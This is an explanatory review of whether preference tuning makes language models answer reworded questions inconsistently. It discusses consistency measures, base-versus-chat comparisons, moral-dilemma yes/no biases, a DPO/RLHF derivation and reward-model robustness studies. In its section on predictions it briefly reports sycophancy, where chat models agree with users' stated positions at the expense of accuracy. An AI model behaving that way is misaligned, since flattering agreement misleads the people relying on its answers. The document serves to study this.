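# Does preference fine-tuning make language models answer reworded questions inconsistently, and does consistency cost helpfulness?

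## What the hypothesis claims

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words come next, to answer differently when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) give an example of two wordings that should get the same answer: "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" If a chat model answers yes to one and no to the other, its answer depends on the wording alone, since both questions have the same subject and neither hints at what the user would like to hear.

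That reversal is imaginary, but similar ones are common. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes tests in which models answered multiple-choice questions from six data sets, each question in its original form and in five paraphrases. On average across the models, 15% to 30% of the questions drew at least two different answers.

One hypothesis is that such reversals come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, especially the part that rewards answers people prefer. On this view, the training makes a model too sensitive to wording, so it changes its answer even when the reworded question means the same thing.

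### How developers make a chat model

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that such a model completes text and does not follow instructions. Given the question about euthanasia, it may well continue with a second survey question or the opening of an essay. Researchers who want to compare a base model with a chat model therefore need a way to get an answer from the base model. Moore and colleagues offered lettered options and recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter.

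The next stage is instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is trained on example requests paired with good answers, and training raises the probability of the example answer given the request. By rewarding imitation, this stage teaches a model to respond to a request, but *From Tokens To Agents* notes that it does not teach which of two acceptable responses is better.

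Preference tuning supplies that missing comparison. People choose which of two answers to the same request they prefer, although developers also use other AI systems as judges, or signals such as upvotes on a web forum. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, developers first train a separate reward model on these choices. The reward model then scores the chat model's new answers, and further training shifts the chat model towards answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts RLHF with a method that bases the reward on a check against a known correct answer. Questions on topics such as euthanasia have no such answer, so the judges' preferences are the only reward available.

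Nothing in this sequence directly rewards a model for giving the same answer to two wordings of a question. A judge compares two answers to one request, and a reward model scores one answer at a time. A thoughtful yes to the first euthanasia question and a thoughtful no to the second could both score well, because no step compares them.

Fine-tuning may still encourage consistency indirectly. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, point out that instruction data sets contain many phrasings of the same task with the same expected behaviour, and suggest that a model could learn from this to ignore the phrasing. Much of the dispute is about whether preference data has a similar effect or the opposite one.

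### What counts as inconsistency

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found that researchers tend to define consistency to suit their own study or leave it undefined, and that some definitions contradict each other. The hypothesis concerns paraphrase consistency, which is how similar a model's answers are across different wordings of the same question.

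Consistency across rewordings has two common measures. Fierro and colleagues take the model's most likely answer under each wording and count how often these answers agree. When the most likely answer changes between wordings, this is called an answer flip. Moore and colleagues compare all the probabilities the model gives to the options, using a distance that is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The two measures can give different results. If rewording a question moves a model from 95% yes to 55% yes, the distance is large but the answer doesn't flip. A move from 51% to 49% flips the answer even though the probabilities barely change.

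Both measures also depend on the wordings asking the same thing, which is a matter of judgement in borderline cases. Moore and colleagues discarded a paraphrase that turned "Should the government provide a path to citizenship" into a question about whether providing one is the government's responsibility. A person could answer the two questions differently without being inconsistent.

Topic consistency is a looser standard that measures how similar a model's stances are across different but related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Many people would answer both the same way, but someone can object to euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal, so low topic consistency may reflect a more nuanced position. Moore and colleagues found a wider gap between base models and their tuned versions on topics than on paraphrases. However,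 the topic results can support a hypothesis about sensitivity to wording only indirectly, while the paraphrase results can support it directly.

A chat model usually draws its answer at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer yes and then no to the same prompt. This sampling variation is unrelated to wording. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, a 2024 post by the research organisation FAR AI, describes a survey that separately measures how reliably a model picks the same option when the prompt stays fixed and how consistent its choices are when the phrasing changes. Novikova and colleagues warn that sampling repeatedly at a high "temperature", a setting that makes unlikely words more frequent, can make a model look more inconsistent than it is in normal use.

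Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separate the two kinds of variation mathematically. They start from a standard identity in statistics:

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the averages of the wordings

The first term is sampling variation and the second is the effect of wording. Four imaginary models illustrate the two terms, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

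| Model | Chance of yes, wording 1 | Chance of yes, wording 2 | Answer flip | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | no | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 10% | yes | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| C | 95% | 55% | no | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| D | 51% | 49% | yes | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Models A and B have almost the same total variance for different reasons. Wording has no effect on A, yet a person who asked it each wording once would get two different answers 48% of the time and could easily mistake this for sensitivity to wording. In B, wording accounts for 64% of the variance. Cox and colleagues use this share as their measure of prompt sensitivity, though they compute it on numerical representations of free-text answers rather than on yes-or-no answers. They also allow for chance differences between averages over a few samples.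 With *n* samples per wording, a model that ignored wording would still show a share of about 1/*n*, so only the excess over 1/*n* counts as prompt sensitivity.

Consistency is also distinct from accuracy, since a model can be consistently wrong. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, criticises using changes in accuracy to measure sensitivity. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording is less sensitive than one that gives a different wrong answer each time, but both score zero on accuracy for every wording. Consistency can also be measured on contested moral questions, where accuracy can't be, and this is one reason researchers who study the values of language models measure it.

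### The hypothesis and its predictions

Wording often carries information. A request to explain a diagnosis "simply" calls for a different answer from a request to explain it "in detail", and people who compare answers will tend to prefer the one that fits the request as written. Preference tuning thus rewards a model for varying its output with small differences in phrasing. According to the hypothesis, the model then also varies its output when the difference in phrasing means nothing. This behavior can be called "over-eager", as long as the term describes a pattern in the outputs and not a motive.

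The hypothesis is a proposed explanation for a measured gap in consistency between base and tuned models. Moore and colleagues found that most of the base models they tested were more consistent than the tuned versions, but they leave the cause open, partly because the models' developers had not released the tuning data. Cox and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and found the chat version more sensitive to paraphrase. They concluded that post-training "may induce post-hoc overfitting", by which they mean that the answer depends on the particular string of tokens and not on what the string means.

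Overfitting and over-eagerness would both produce flips, but the direction of the flips should differ. If a model has tied its answers to particular strings, there is no reason to expect the flips to go in any one direction. If it is responding to supposed hints, they should lean towards whatever answer the wording seems to invite.

Another claim that tuning is to blame comes from a study of moral dilemmas by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 was biased towards answering "no", while the pretrained version was not, and that Maier attributed the bias to efforts to align the model for use as a chatbot. However, the rewordings in that study reverse the question. In an example from 404 Media, "do you quit?" becomes "do you stay?", so a model that answers no to both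 contradicts itself. The model is responding too little to the change in the question, so the finding supports the idea that tuning can damage consistency, but not that it does so through eagerness.

Four testable predictions follow from the hypothesis. In them, a tuned model is one that has gone through instruction tuning, preference tuning or both.

1. Tuned models are less consistent across paraphrases than the base models they came from.
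2. The loss appears at preference tuning, not at instruction tuning.
3. The loss goes together with following users' cues, that is, hints in the prompt at a wanted answer.
4. Removing the loss costs useful responsiveness.

The hypothesis needs at least Prediction 1 to hold, since otherwise there is nothing to explain. Even then, many explanations remain possible, including overfitting, because a finished chat model differs from its base model by every stage of training in between. High sensitivity in a fine-tuned model therefore does not reveal how fine-tuning changed it, and *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) makes the same point about low sensitivity.

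Testing Prediction 2 therefore requires measuring one model before and after each stage. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026), summarising earlier work, states that instruction tuning raises average performance and leaves prompt sensitivity largely intact. This finding doesn't count against the hypothesis, which is that preference tuning causes the loss of consistency. A loss that was already complete after instruction tuning would count against it.

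Prediction 3 distinguishes the hypothesis from a general complaint about tuning. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that chat models agree more with users who sound more committed to a position, and that rewriting the user's statement as a question reduces the agreement. This is called sycophancy when the model follows a cue from the user at the expense of accuracy or its own earlier answer. The euthanasia pair contains no such cue, because both wordings are neutral questions. Connecting the two phenomena requires evidence that models which change their answers to neutral rewordings are also the ones that defer to users' opinions, or that one change in training affects both. Without that evidence, sensitivity to wording and sycophancy could be two separate faults that occur in the same products.

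Prediction 4 is that training a model to ignore rewordings will make its answers less helpful. If flips are a by-product of responsiveness to what users want, this training should also make the model less sensitive to differences that matter. If developers can remove the flips without any such loss, the link between flips and responsiveness looks doubtful.

Some researchers see value in a degree of inconsistency. Novikova and colleagues allow that it may reflect an ability to adapt to different contexts or user needs, and Moore said in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) that "Often, we don't want perfect consistency." Moore's reason was that models should represent a range of views on contested questions. This is a different benefit from responding well to a request, and a model could provide it by laying out several positions in every answer, however the question is worded.

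Two rival views challenge the hypothesis's premise. Fierro and colleagues compared ten instruction-tuned models with the base model LLaMA-7b and found the tuned ones more consistent on most measures, the opposite of prediction 1. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to rewording to the scoring, which may rely on the probabilities of fixed options or reject a correct answer because it uses a synonym. If so, any account of training would have less inconsistency to explain.

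## Studies that find tuned models less consistent than base models

Moore and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for Prediction 1, that tuning lowers paraphrase consistency. They compared three base models with their tuned versions. Two of the tuned models were less consistent across paraphrases than their base models, while the third, Llama 3, was most likely more consistent. The gap between base and tuned models is wider on topic consistency, but that measure tests the prediction only indirectly.

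### How the test worked

Moore and colleagues used GPT-4, a chat model from OpenAI, to write most of their data set. GPT-4 listed controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, wrote questions with two possible answers on each topic, and marked whether each answer supported or opposed the topic. They then instructed it to rephrase every question without changing the meaning or pushing the reader towards either answer.

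The total of 8,005 questions on 335 topics counts each paraphrase and each translation as a separate question. The most relevant subset here, controversial American topics in English, has 653 prompts covering 28 topics, with about five questions per topic and five wordings per question.

Two authors read all the English paraphrases. They removed three of 657 on controversial topics because the meaning had shifted, and none of 396 on uncontroversial topics. In the other three languages, hired annotators judged only 69% of the paraphrases they saw to be equivalent to the original, so the English results are a much better test of sensitivity to wording.

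The researchers tested base and tuned versions of three models: Llama 2 and Llama 3, each with 70 billion parameters, and Yi, with 34 billion. They left out smaller models that couldn't reliably answer multiple-choice questions. They also tested some tuned models, including GPT-4o, without a base version for comparison.

The researchers put the lettered answers in random order. They recorded the probability of each letter instead of sampling an answer, so the scores contain no sampling variation. They also checked that the letters received most of the probability, because the comparison would mean little if a model was likely to write something else.

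Only the base models needed a worked example to answer in the right format, so the researchers first showed them the question "Is this a question?" with the answer "yes". This example may have made the base models' answers steadier, in which case part of the measured gap comes from the prompt rather than the training.

### The distance measure

Each wording of a question yields a probability distribution over answers, such as 90% yes and 10% no. Moore and colleagues compute the distance between the distributions for different wordings.

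1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how poorly one distribution, M, stands in for another, P. For each answer, multiply its probability under P by the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under P and M, then add up the results: KL(P, M) = Σ P(c) × ln[P(c) / M(c)]. It is zero when P and M are identical.
2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence makes this symmetric. Take M as the midpoint between P and Q, and average the divergence of each from it: JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M).
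3. The centroid is the distribution with the smallest total Jensen-Shannon divergence from all the wordings' distributions. It serves as the model's typical answer to the question.
4. The score is the average divergence between each wording's distribution and the centroid. A higher score means less consistency.

With two possible answers, a model is most inconsistent when it is certain of yes under one wording and certain of no under the other. The centroid is then 50% yes and 50% no. The midpoint between certain yes and the centroid is 75% yes, so the two Kullback-Leibler terms are 0.288 and 0.144, and their average is 0.216. The calculation for certain no gives the same average.

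However, the researchers give the highest possible score as about .46, which is the square root of 0.216. When they add a third answer, "neutral", they give a maximum of about .56, which is the square root of the 0.318 that the formula yields. The published scores therefore appear to be square roots, although neither the formulas nor the appendix mentions one.

Taking the square root doesn't change which of two individual scores is higher, but it changes the percentage difference between them. Llama 3's chat version has a mean topic score of .19 and its base model .12, which the researchers describe as a difference of about 60%. Squaring the two means gives .036 and .014, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. Neither figure measures how many more answers changed.

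The four imaginary models from the first section show what affects the score. The last column gives the result of the formula, with the square root, for each model's two wordings.

| Model | Chance of yes, wording 1 | Chance of yes, wording 2 | Answer flip | Score (maximum .46) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | no | .00 |
| B | 90% | 10% | yes | .32 |
| C | 95% | 55% | no | .18 |
| D | 51% | 49% | yes | .01 |

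C and D show that a mean of .19 could reflect many flips or none, and that tuning can raise the score just by making a model more confident.

### The gap on topics

The spread differs greatly, which the mean does not show. Moore and colleagues report these topic scores for the American topics in English, where a higher score means less consistency.

| | Mean | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
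| Llama 3, base | .12 | .07 | .20 |
| Llama 3, chat | .19 | .00 | .45 |
| People (n=84) | .29 | .00 | .44 |

The base model was about equally consistent on every topic. The chat model's inconsistency score was about .4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights, where the base model scored about .1. The chat model was thus less consistent than the base model on euthanasia and more consistent on women's rights. If tuning had made it oversensitive to wording in general, its consistency would probably have fallen on every topic.

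The questions themselves explain much of this contrast. These are the five on euthanasia, slightly shortened:

- Could legalizing euthanasia lead to a slippery slope?
- Could it be misused if it were legal?
- Is it morally acceptable?
- Should individuals have the right to decide when and how they die?
- Should it be legalized?

Someone who favours legal euthanasia but takes the risks seriously could answer yes to all five questions. If the data set counts a yes to each of the first two as opposition, that person has given three answers in support and two against. The formula gives a score of about .45 for these five answers if each is given with certainty. This coherent position would score as high as the chat model did on its least consistent topic.

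Answering yes to any of the four questions on women's rights expresses support for those rights. The questions cover sexual harassment, protection from workplace discrimination, reproductive decisions and equal pay, and a person who answers yes to all four scores 0. The researchers had deleted a fifth question, which asked whether women's rights are adequately protected in the respondent's country. A supporter of women's rights could easily have answered no to it.

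A model that said yes to everything would therefore look very inconsistent on euthanasia and perfectly consistent on women's rights, much as Llama 3's chat version did. The researchers found that the models leaned towards yes, but when they kept only the questions where yes means support, overall consistency changed little. The lean towards yes is unlikely to explain the results as a whole, though it could still matter on particular topics.

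Moore and colleagues acknowledge that topic inconsistency "may not be a reasonable measure", because the questions on one topic may be less alike than those on another. They write that this may explain why both people and models score high. Such differences between topics don't explain why the base and chat versions of Llama 3 differ, since both answered the same questions. But a chat model that takes clear and nuanced positions on euthanasia would score worse than a base model that gives vague answers to all five questions.

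The comparison between controversial and uncontroversial topics has similar weaknesses. Llama 3's chat version was more than twice as consistent on the uncontroversial topics, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. For American topics in English, answering "yes" meant support in 94% of the uncontroversial questions but only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that tends to answer "yes" has fewer chances to contradict itself on the uncontroversial topics. GPT-4's topic labels are also rough. Annotators agreed that 77% of the topics it had labelled controversial were controversial, but they also considered 46% of the topics it had labelled uncontroversial controversial.

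The researchers say that the scores for people probably overstate human inconsistency, because participants could answer only yes or no. They were recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each change of answer counted as a move from complete certainty to its opposite, while a model that moved from 55% yes to 45% yes added very little to its score. The difference between people and models shrank when the researchers used a measure based only on final answers. The figures of .29 and .19 are therefore weak evidence that the chat model answers more consistently than people do.

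### The gap on paraphrases

Moore and colleagues describe the paraphrase results in two incompatible ways. According to the relevant figure's caption, base models are more consistent than tuned ones, except for Llama 3 on paraphrases. According to the main text, Llama 3's chat version is about 33% less consistent on paraphrases than its base model, and all the other chat models are more consistent than theirs. If the main text is right, most of the paraphrase results contradict the paper's general conclusion.

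The caption is probably correct. Just before this statement, the text also describes Llama 3's chat version as about 60% more consistent than its base model on topics. The researchers write the opposite elsewhere, and the means of .19 and .12 show that the 60% claim is wrong. Both sentences make sense if "consistent" is a mistake for "inconsistent". The chat version would then be about 60% more inconsistent on topics, which fits the means, and about 33% less inconsistent on paraphrases, which fits the caption.

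On this reading, tuning was associated with lower paraphrase consistency in Llama 2 and Yi, but higher consistency in Llama 3. Cox and colleagues' comparison of free-text answers also found lower consistency in tuned Llama 2, so that finding doesn't depend on one scoring method. Support for Prediction 1 beyond Llama 2 is weaker because it comes only from Yi, and Llama 3, the newest of the three pairs, shows the opposite result.

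Llama 3 also shows that topic consistency can be a misleading proxy for paraphrase consistency. Its chat version was less consistent than its base model on related questions, such as the euthanasia questions, but more consistent on reworded ones.

Even paraphrases that pass a check by hand can differ slightly in meaning. Censorship was among the least consistent topics. One wording asks whether national security *can* justify censorship, and another asks whether using national security as a justification is *appropriate*. A careful reader might answer yes to the first, because some extreme case could justify it, and no to the second. The base and tuned models are given the same wordings, so these differences alone can't produce a gap in consistency. But if tuning made a model better at noticing them, its consistency score could fall because its comprehension had improved.

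Moore and colleagues also compared the models with 81 people, who each answered one question per topic in all its wordings. They found the models at least as consistent as these participants, and they describe large models as "relatively consistent" across paraphrases. The comparison favours the models, because the participants could again answer only yes or no.

Moore and colleagues had no access to the tuning data, so they could only speculate about the cause. They suspect that the content of the data matters, and they suggest that safety training may fail to generalize beyond the situations it covers. A model trained to be careful about certain requests might then be careful under one wording and not another. This inconsistency would be a side effect of tuning, but it would have little to do with eagerness to please.

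Another of their experiments bears more directly on eagerness. They gave the models a questionnaire that describes people, such as a woman who values new ideas and creativity, and asks how similar each person is to the respondent. They added an instruction to answer according to a named value, either the one the item was designed to measure (self-direction in this example) or an unrelated one such as universalism. The unrelated values influenced the answers more than the relevant ones did, whereas a model that picks up hints about the wanted answer should respond most to the relevant value.

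The added words changed the answers, but not in the direction their meaning suggests. The models seem to have responded more to specific wording than to what a user wants. This evidence is limited because an instruction to follow an abstract value differs from a user's stated opinion. The models may also have understood the values without applying them to the questionnaire.

### Advice that depends on "yes" and "no"

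Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked chat models to make or advise on decisions in moral dilemmas and compared the results with people's answers. They also compared a tuned model with its base model. Their rewordings reverse the question, so a consistent model has to change its answer.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes the first study, which used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the benefits of an act against a moral rule. The models were more altruistic than the participants and had a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing over acting.

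In this design, when a question asks whether to act, a "no" could reflect either omission bias, which is a preference for inaction, or a tendency to answer "no". The second study therefore varied the phrasing while keeping the physical action the same. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One wording asks whether to leave the call and help, and the other asks whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

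Imagine a model that answers no to the first wording 80% of the time and no to the second 60% of the time. It chooses to help in 20% of its answers to the first and 60% of its answers to the second. Two averages separate the two biases:

- The model chooses to help 40% of the time on average. If people in the same dilemma help more often, the model has a stronger omission bias.
- The model says no 70% of the time on average. Without a preference for either word this figure would be 50%, whatever the model thought about helping, because each no in favour of one choice would be matched by a no in favour of the other.

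This imaginary model usually advises against helping under the first wording and in favour of it under the second. Cheung and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a second, preregistered study with 490 participants. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 tended to answer no, but GPT-4o and people did not. According to the news site PsyPost, the biases appeared across different kinds of dilemma and prompting methods.

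The final study examined where the biases come from. The chat version of Llama 3.1 was biased towards answering no and the pretrained version was not, as described in the first section, and PsyPost reports the same difference for omission bias. Centaur, a version of Llama that its developers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments, showed neither bias. This suggests that further training alone doesn't create the biases, and that something specific to training a chat assistant does.

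This evidence comes from only one family of models. A model can also lack a bias and still be inconsistent. If it picked answers at random, it would show no preference for yes or no, or for action or inaction, but its advice would often reverse. The pretrained model's result supports Prediction 1 only if that model also took clear positions on the dilemmas.

The lean towards no also appears to conflict with the lean towards yes that Moore and colleagues found on survey questions. The two studies had only GPT-4o in common and used different kinds of question, so both findings can be right. But tuning evidently doesn't give every model a fixed preference for one word. A model might prefer no when a question proposes an action with possible victims, and yes when a question asks whether it shares an opinion.

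Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that an ordinary yes-or-no question ties together the verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's position among the options. Reversing the question shows that something changed the answer, but not which of the three it was. To separate their effects on the lean, Huang varied the direction of the question, the order of the options and the labels on the answers independently. The study tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials.

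The largest apparent preferences for yes or no came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but the fuller design found a bias of up to 0.42 toward one verdict, whatever word expressed it. A simple reversal can miss this bias because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Asking the models to reason before answering changed the biases but did not remove them.

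Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text and had a second model convert each decision into an answer. These answers had a median correlation of 0.87 with a separate graded measure of each model's position. A chat model's position on a dilemma can thus be fairly stable even when its forced yes-or-no answers appear to contradict each other.

This leaves two explanations for the difference Cheung and colleagues found. Tuning may have changed how Llama 3.1 judges the dilemmas, or only how it uses the words "yes" and "no". The second change would still matter to someone who asks for a one-word answer, but it would have little effect on advice written out in full. Telling the two explanations apart would require running Huang's design on both the chat and pretrained versions of Llama 3.1.

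## How preference tuning could make answers depend on wording

Under the formulas behind preference tuning, a small difference in reward between two wordings can produce a large difference between the answers, which could make a model less consistent.

### What the formulas reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual objective of RLHF. Write x for a prompt and y for an answer. The starting model, which has normally had instruction tuning already, gives the answer a probability π₀(y|x). The model in training gives it π(y|x), and the reward model gives it a score r(x, y). Training tries to maximise

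average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The average runs over the training prompts and the model's own answers to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section. Here it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point on the same prompt. The number β sets the penalty for moving, which keeps the answers close to the original ones unless β is low enough for the reward to dominate.

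The standard assumption about the judges' choices, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a judge picks answer A over answer B with probability σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the difference in scores into a probability, which is 50% when the scores are equal. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the judges' choices as well as possible.

DPO aims at the same result without a separate reward model. For one pair, with w as the preferred answer and l as the rejected one, its loss is

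−ln σ(β ln[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] − β ln[π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)])

The loss falls as training makes w more likely relative to l than it was in the starting model. DPO uses β ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] in place of the reward, so anyone with both the starting and trained models can calculate the trained model's implicit reward.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the two wordings of the euthanasia question. The RLHF average has a separate term for each wording and no term that contains both. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the RLHF objective as an average of "decoupled per-x objectives". Each DPO pair likewise belongs to one prompt. The best probabilities for x₁ therefore don't depend on x₂.

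### From a small reward difference to a different answer

The best probabilities for a single prompt follow in four steps. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the first three.

1. Choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], on the condition that they add up to 1.
2. Set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. This gives r(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0, where λ is a constant that enforces the condition.
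3. Solve for the probability: π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). The divisor Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every answer to the prompt.
4. Divide the probability of "yes" by the probability of "no", so that Z(x) cancels, and take the logarithm.

The result concerns the log-odds of yes, which are zero at even odds and positive when yes is more likely:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + [r(x, yes) − r(x, no)] / β

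Suppose the starting model is evenly split between "yes" and "no" under both wordings, and β is 0.1. The reward model scores "yes" 0.15 higher than "no" under the first wording and 0.15 lower under the second. Dividing by β gives shifts of +1.5 and −1.5 in the log-odds of "yes", so its probability becomes 0.82 under the first wording and 0.18 under the second. The most likely answer now depends on the wording, although the starting model treated both wordings the same.

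The size of the effect depends on β:

| β | Chance of yes, wording 1 | Chance of yes, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simpler reward that only separates valid answers from invalid ones. Once β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the starting model.

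Judges' preferences need to differ only slightly between the two wordings to produce the first row of the table. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 0.15 means that judges choose the higher-scoring answer 54% of the time. If 54% of judges prefer "yes" as the answer to the first wording and 46% prefer it for the second, a model trained with β = 0.1 would say yes 82% of the time to the first wording and 18% of the time to the second.

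A gap of that size could easily be noise. If judges were evenly split and 100 of them compared the answers to one wording, the result would be at least as lopsided as 54 to 46 about half the time. A reward model learns from many prompts, which should average out much of this noise, but whatever remains is divided by β along with the rest of the reward. That would be overfitting. Judges who reward the model for taking a hint in the wording could produce the same gap, which would be over-eagerness, and the formula gives no way to distinguish the two.

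DPO can push the answers to the two wordings further apart than the table suggests. If its data contained one comparison for each euthanasia wording, and the two judges happened to choose opposite answers, training on these two pairs alone would keep pushing the answers apart until the developers stopped it. This is because the loss on each pair keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely, rather than reaching a minimum at moderate odds.

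Rewording a question can also change the reward without changing the model's answers, because only a change in the differences between the answers' scores matters. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the best probabilities unchanged, since dividing by Z(x) cancels the addition. If a reward model scored every answer two points higher when the question included "please", the trained model would answer as before.

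The derivation also assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. In a real network, the same weights produce the answers to both wordings, so an update that makes yes more likely under one will usually make it more likely under the other. Training also covers only a small sample of possible prompts. Generalization may therefore keep the answers to paraphrases similar even though the objective doesn't. The figures in the table are better read as showing the direction in which the objective shifts the probabilities than as a forecast.

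### Whether real rewards depend on wording

The mechanism depends on a reward model whose preference between two answers changes when someone rewords the question. In an early study of reward models, *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for nearly the opposite fault, a preference that stays the same when the question's meaning changes. They collected pairs of instructions that look alike but need different answers. For example, one asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other for those in additive models. For the subtractive question, a good reward model should score "cyan, magenta and yellow" higher than the additive question's answer.

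Reward models built on LLaMA-7B did so in 53.6% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Three of the researchers answered 100 of the items, and their majority vote was right 82.8% of the time. In a second test, the reward models scored an answer higher with its own instruction than with the lookalike in 49.4% of cases. This second result matters less for training because it compares scores across prompts, and those scores can differ by an amount that has no effect on the trained model.

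Shen and colleagues then trained two chat models, one using a standard reward model and the other using a reward model trained on such pairs. Human raters compared their answers to 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The second chat model scored higher on usefulness, at 57.8% against 50.9%, while relevance and factual accuracy barely differed. On MT-Bench, a test that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10, the second model also scored higher on single questions (3.89 against 3.44) and longer conversations (3.18 against 2.39).

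This shows that a fault in the reward model can reach the chat model. But that fault is a failure to respond to changes in meaning, while the hypothesis requires a response to changes in wording that leave the meaning the same. The outcomes also measured quality, and a more useful chat model could still answer two paraphrases differently.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models are sensitive to superficial changes in text, as the hypothesis requires. They altered the text of RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher, in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some changes were artificial, such as adding quotation marks, and others were realistic, such as typing errors and paraphrases written by another language model. Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy. On maths problems, swapping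 the format of the final answers between the right and wrong solutions could cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

Paraphrases did less damage than most other changes. The researchers report results for a reward model trained in the standard way and for a "regularized" one, which they penalised during training for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently.

| Type of question | Accuracy on original text, standard | Accuracy on original text, regularized | Points lost to paraphrasing, standard | Points lost to paraphrasing, regularized |
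|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 4.9 | 5.5 |

A loss of five points means the ranking reversed in at least 5% of cases. The share could be much higher, because rankings that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong. But Wu and colleagues paraphrased the answers as well as the prompt, so the loss may come partly or wholly from the wording of the answers, which the hypothesis doesn't cover.

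Zhou and Li (2026) removed this ambiguity in *RMGAP* by keeping the answers fixed. For each of 1,097 tasks, they generated four answers in different styles, such as formal and terse or casual and long. They wrote a prompt to suit each answer and two paraphrases of that prompt. For example, one prompt asks for a "precise, objective definition" of armed robbery for legal documents, and a paraphrase asks for an "exact, neutral" one. A reward model counts as consistent on a set of three prompts if it ranks the four answers in the same order for all three.

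Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the most accurate of the 24 reward models tested, was consistent in 58% of cases, and no model exceeded about 60%. This comes close to directly testing whether rewording a question changes the difference in reward between its answers, and the results suggest that such changes are common. But a case counts as inconsistent if even one of the six pairs formed by its four answers swaps order under one wording, and when the two answers are nearly equal, the swap may involve only a tiny change in reward. Some paraphrases may also ask for a slightly different style, because they only had to pass a loose automatic check of similarity, and only a fifth of the tasks were also inspected manually.

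Zhou and Li calculated the implicit rewards of two of the tested models, both chat models trained with DPO. An implicit reward measures how much training raised or lowered an answer's probability. The rewards ranked the answers the same way across all three wordings in about 56% of cases for one model and 59% for the other. When the ranking changed, DPO must have raised one answer's probability relative to another's under one wording and lowered it under a different wording, as in the worked example. These results don't show whether the final answers became less consistent, because that also depends on how the starting model treated the same wordings.

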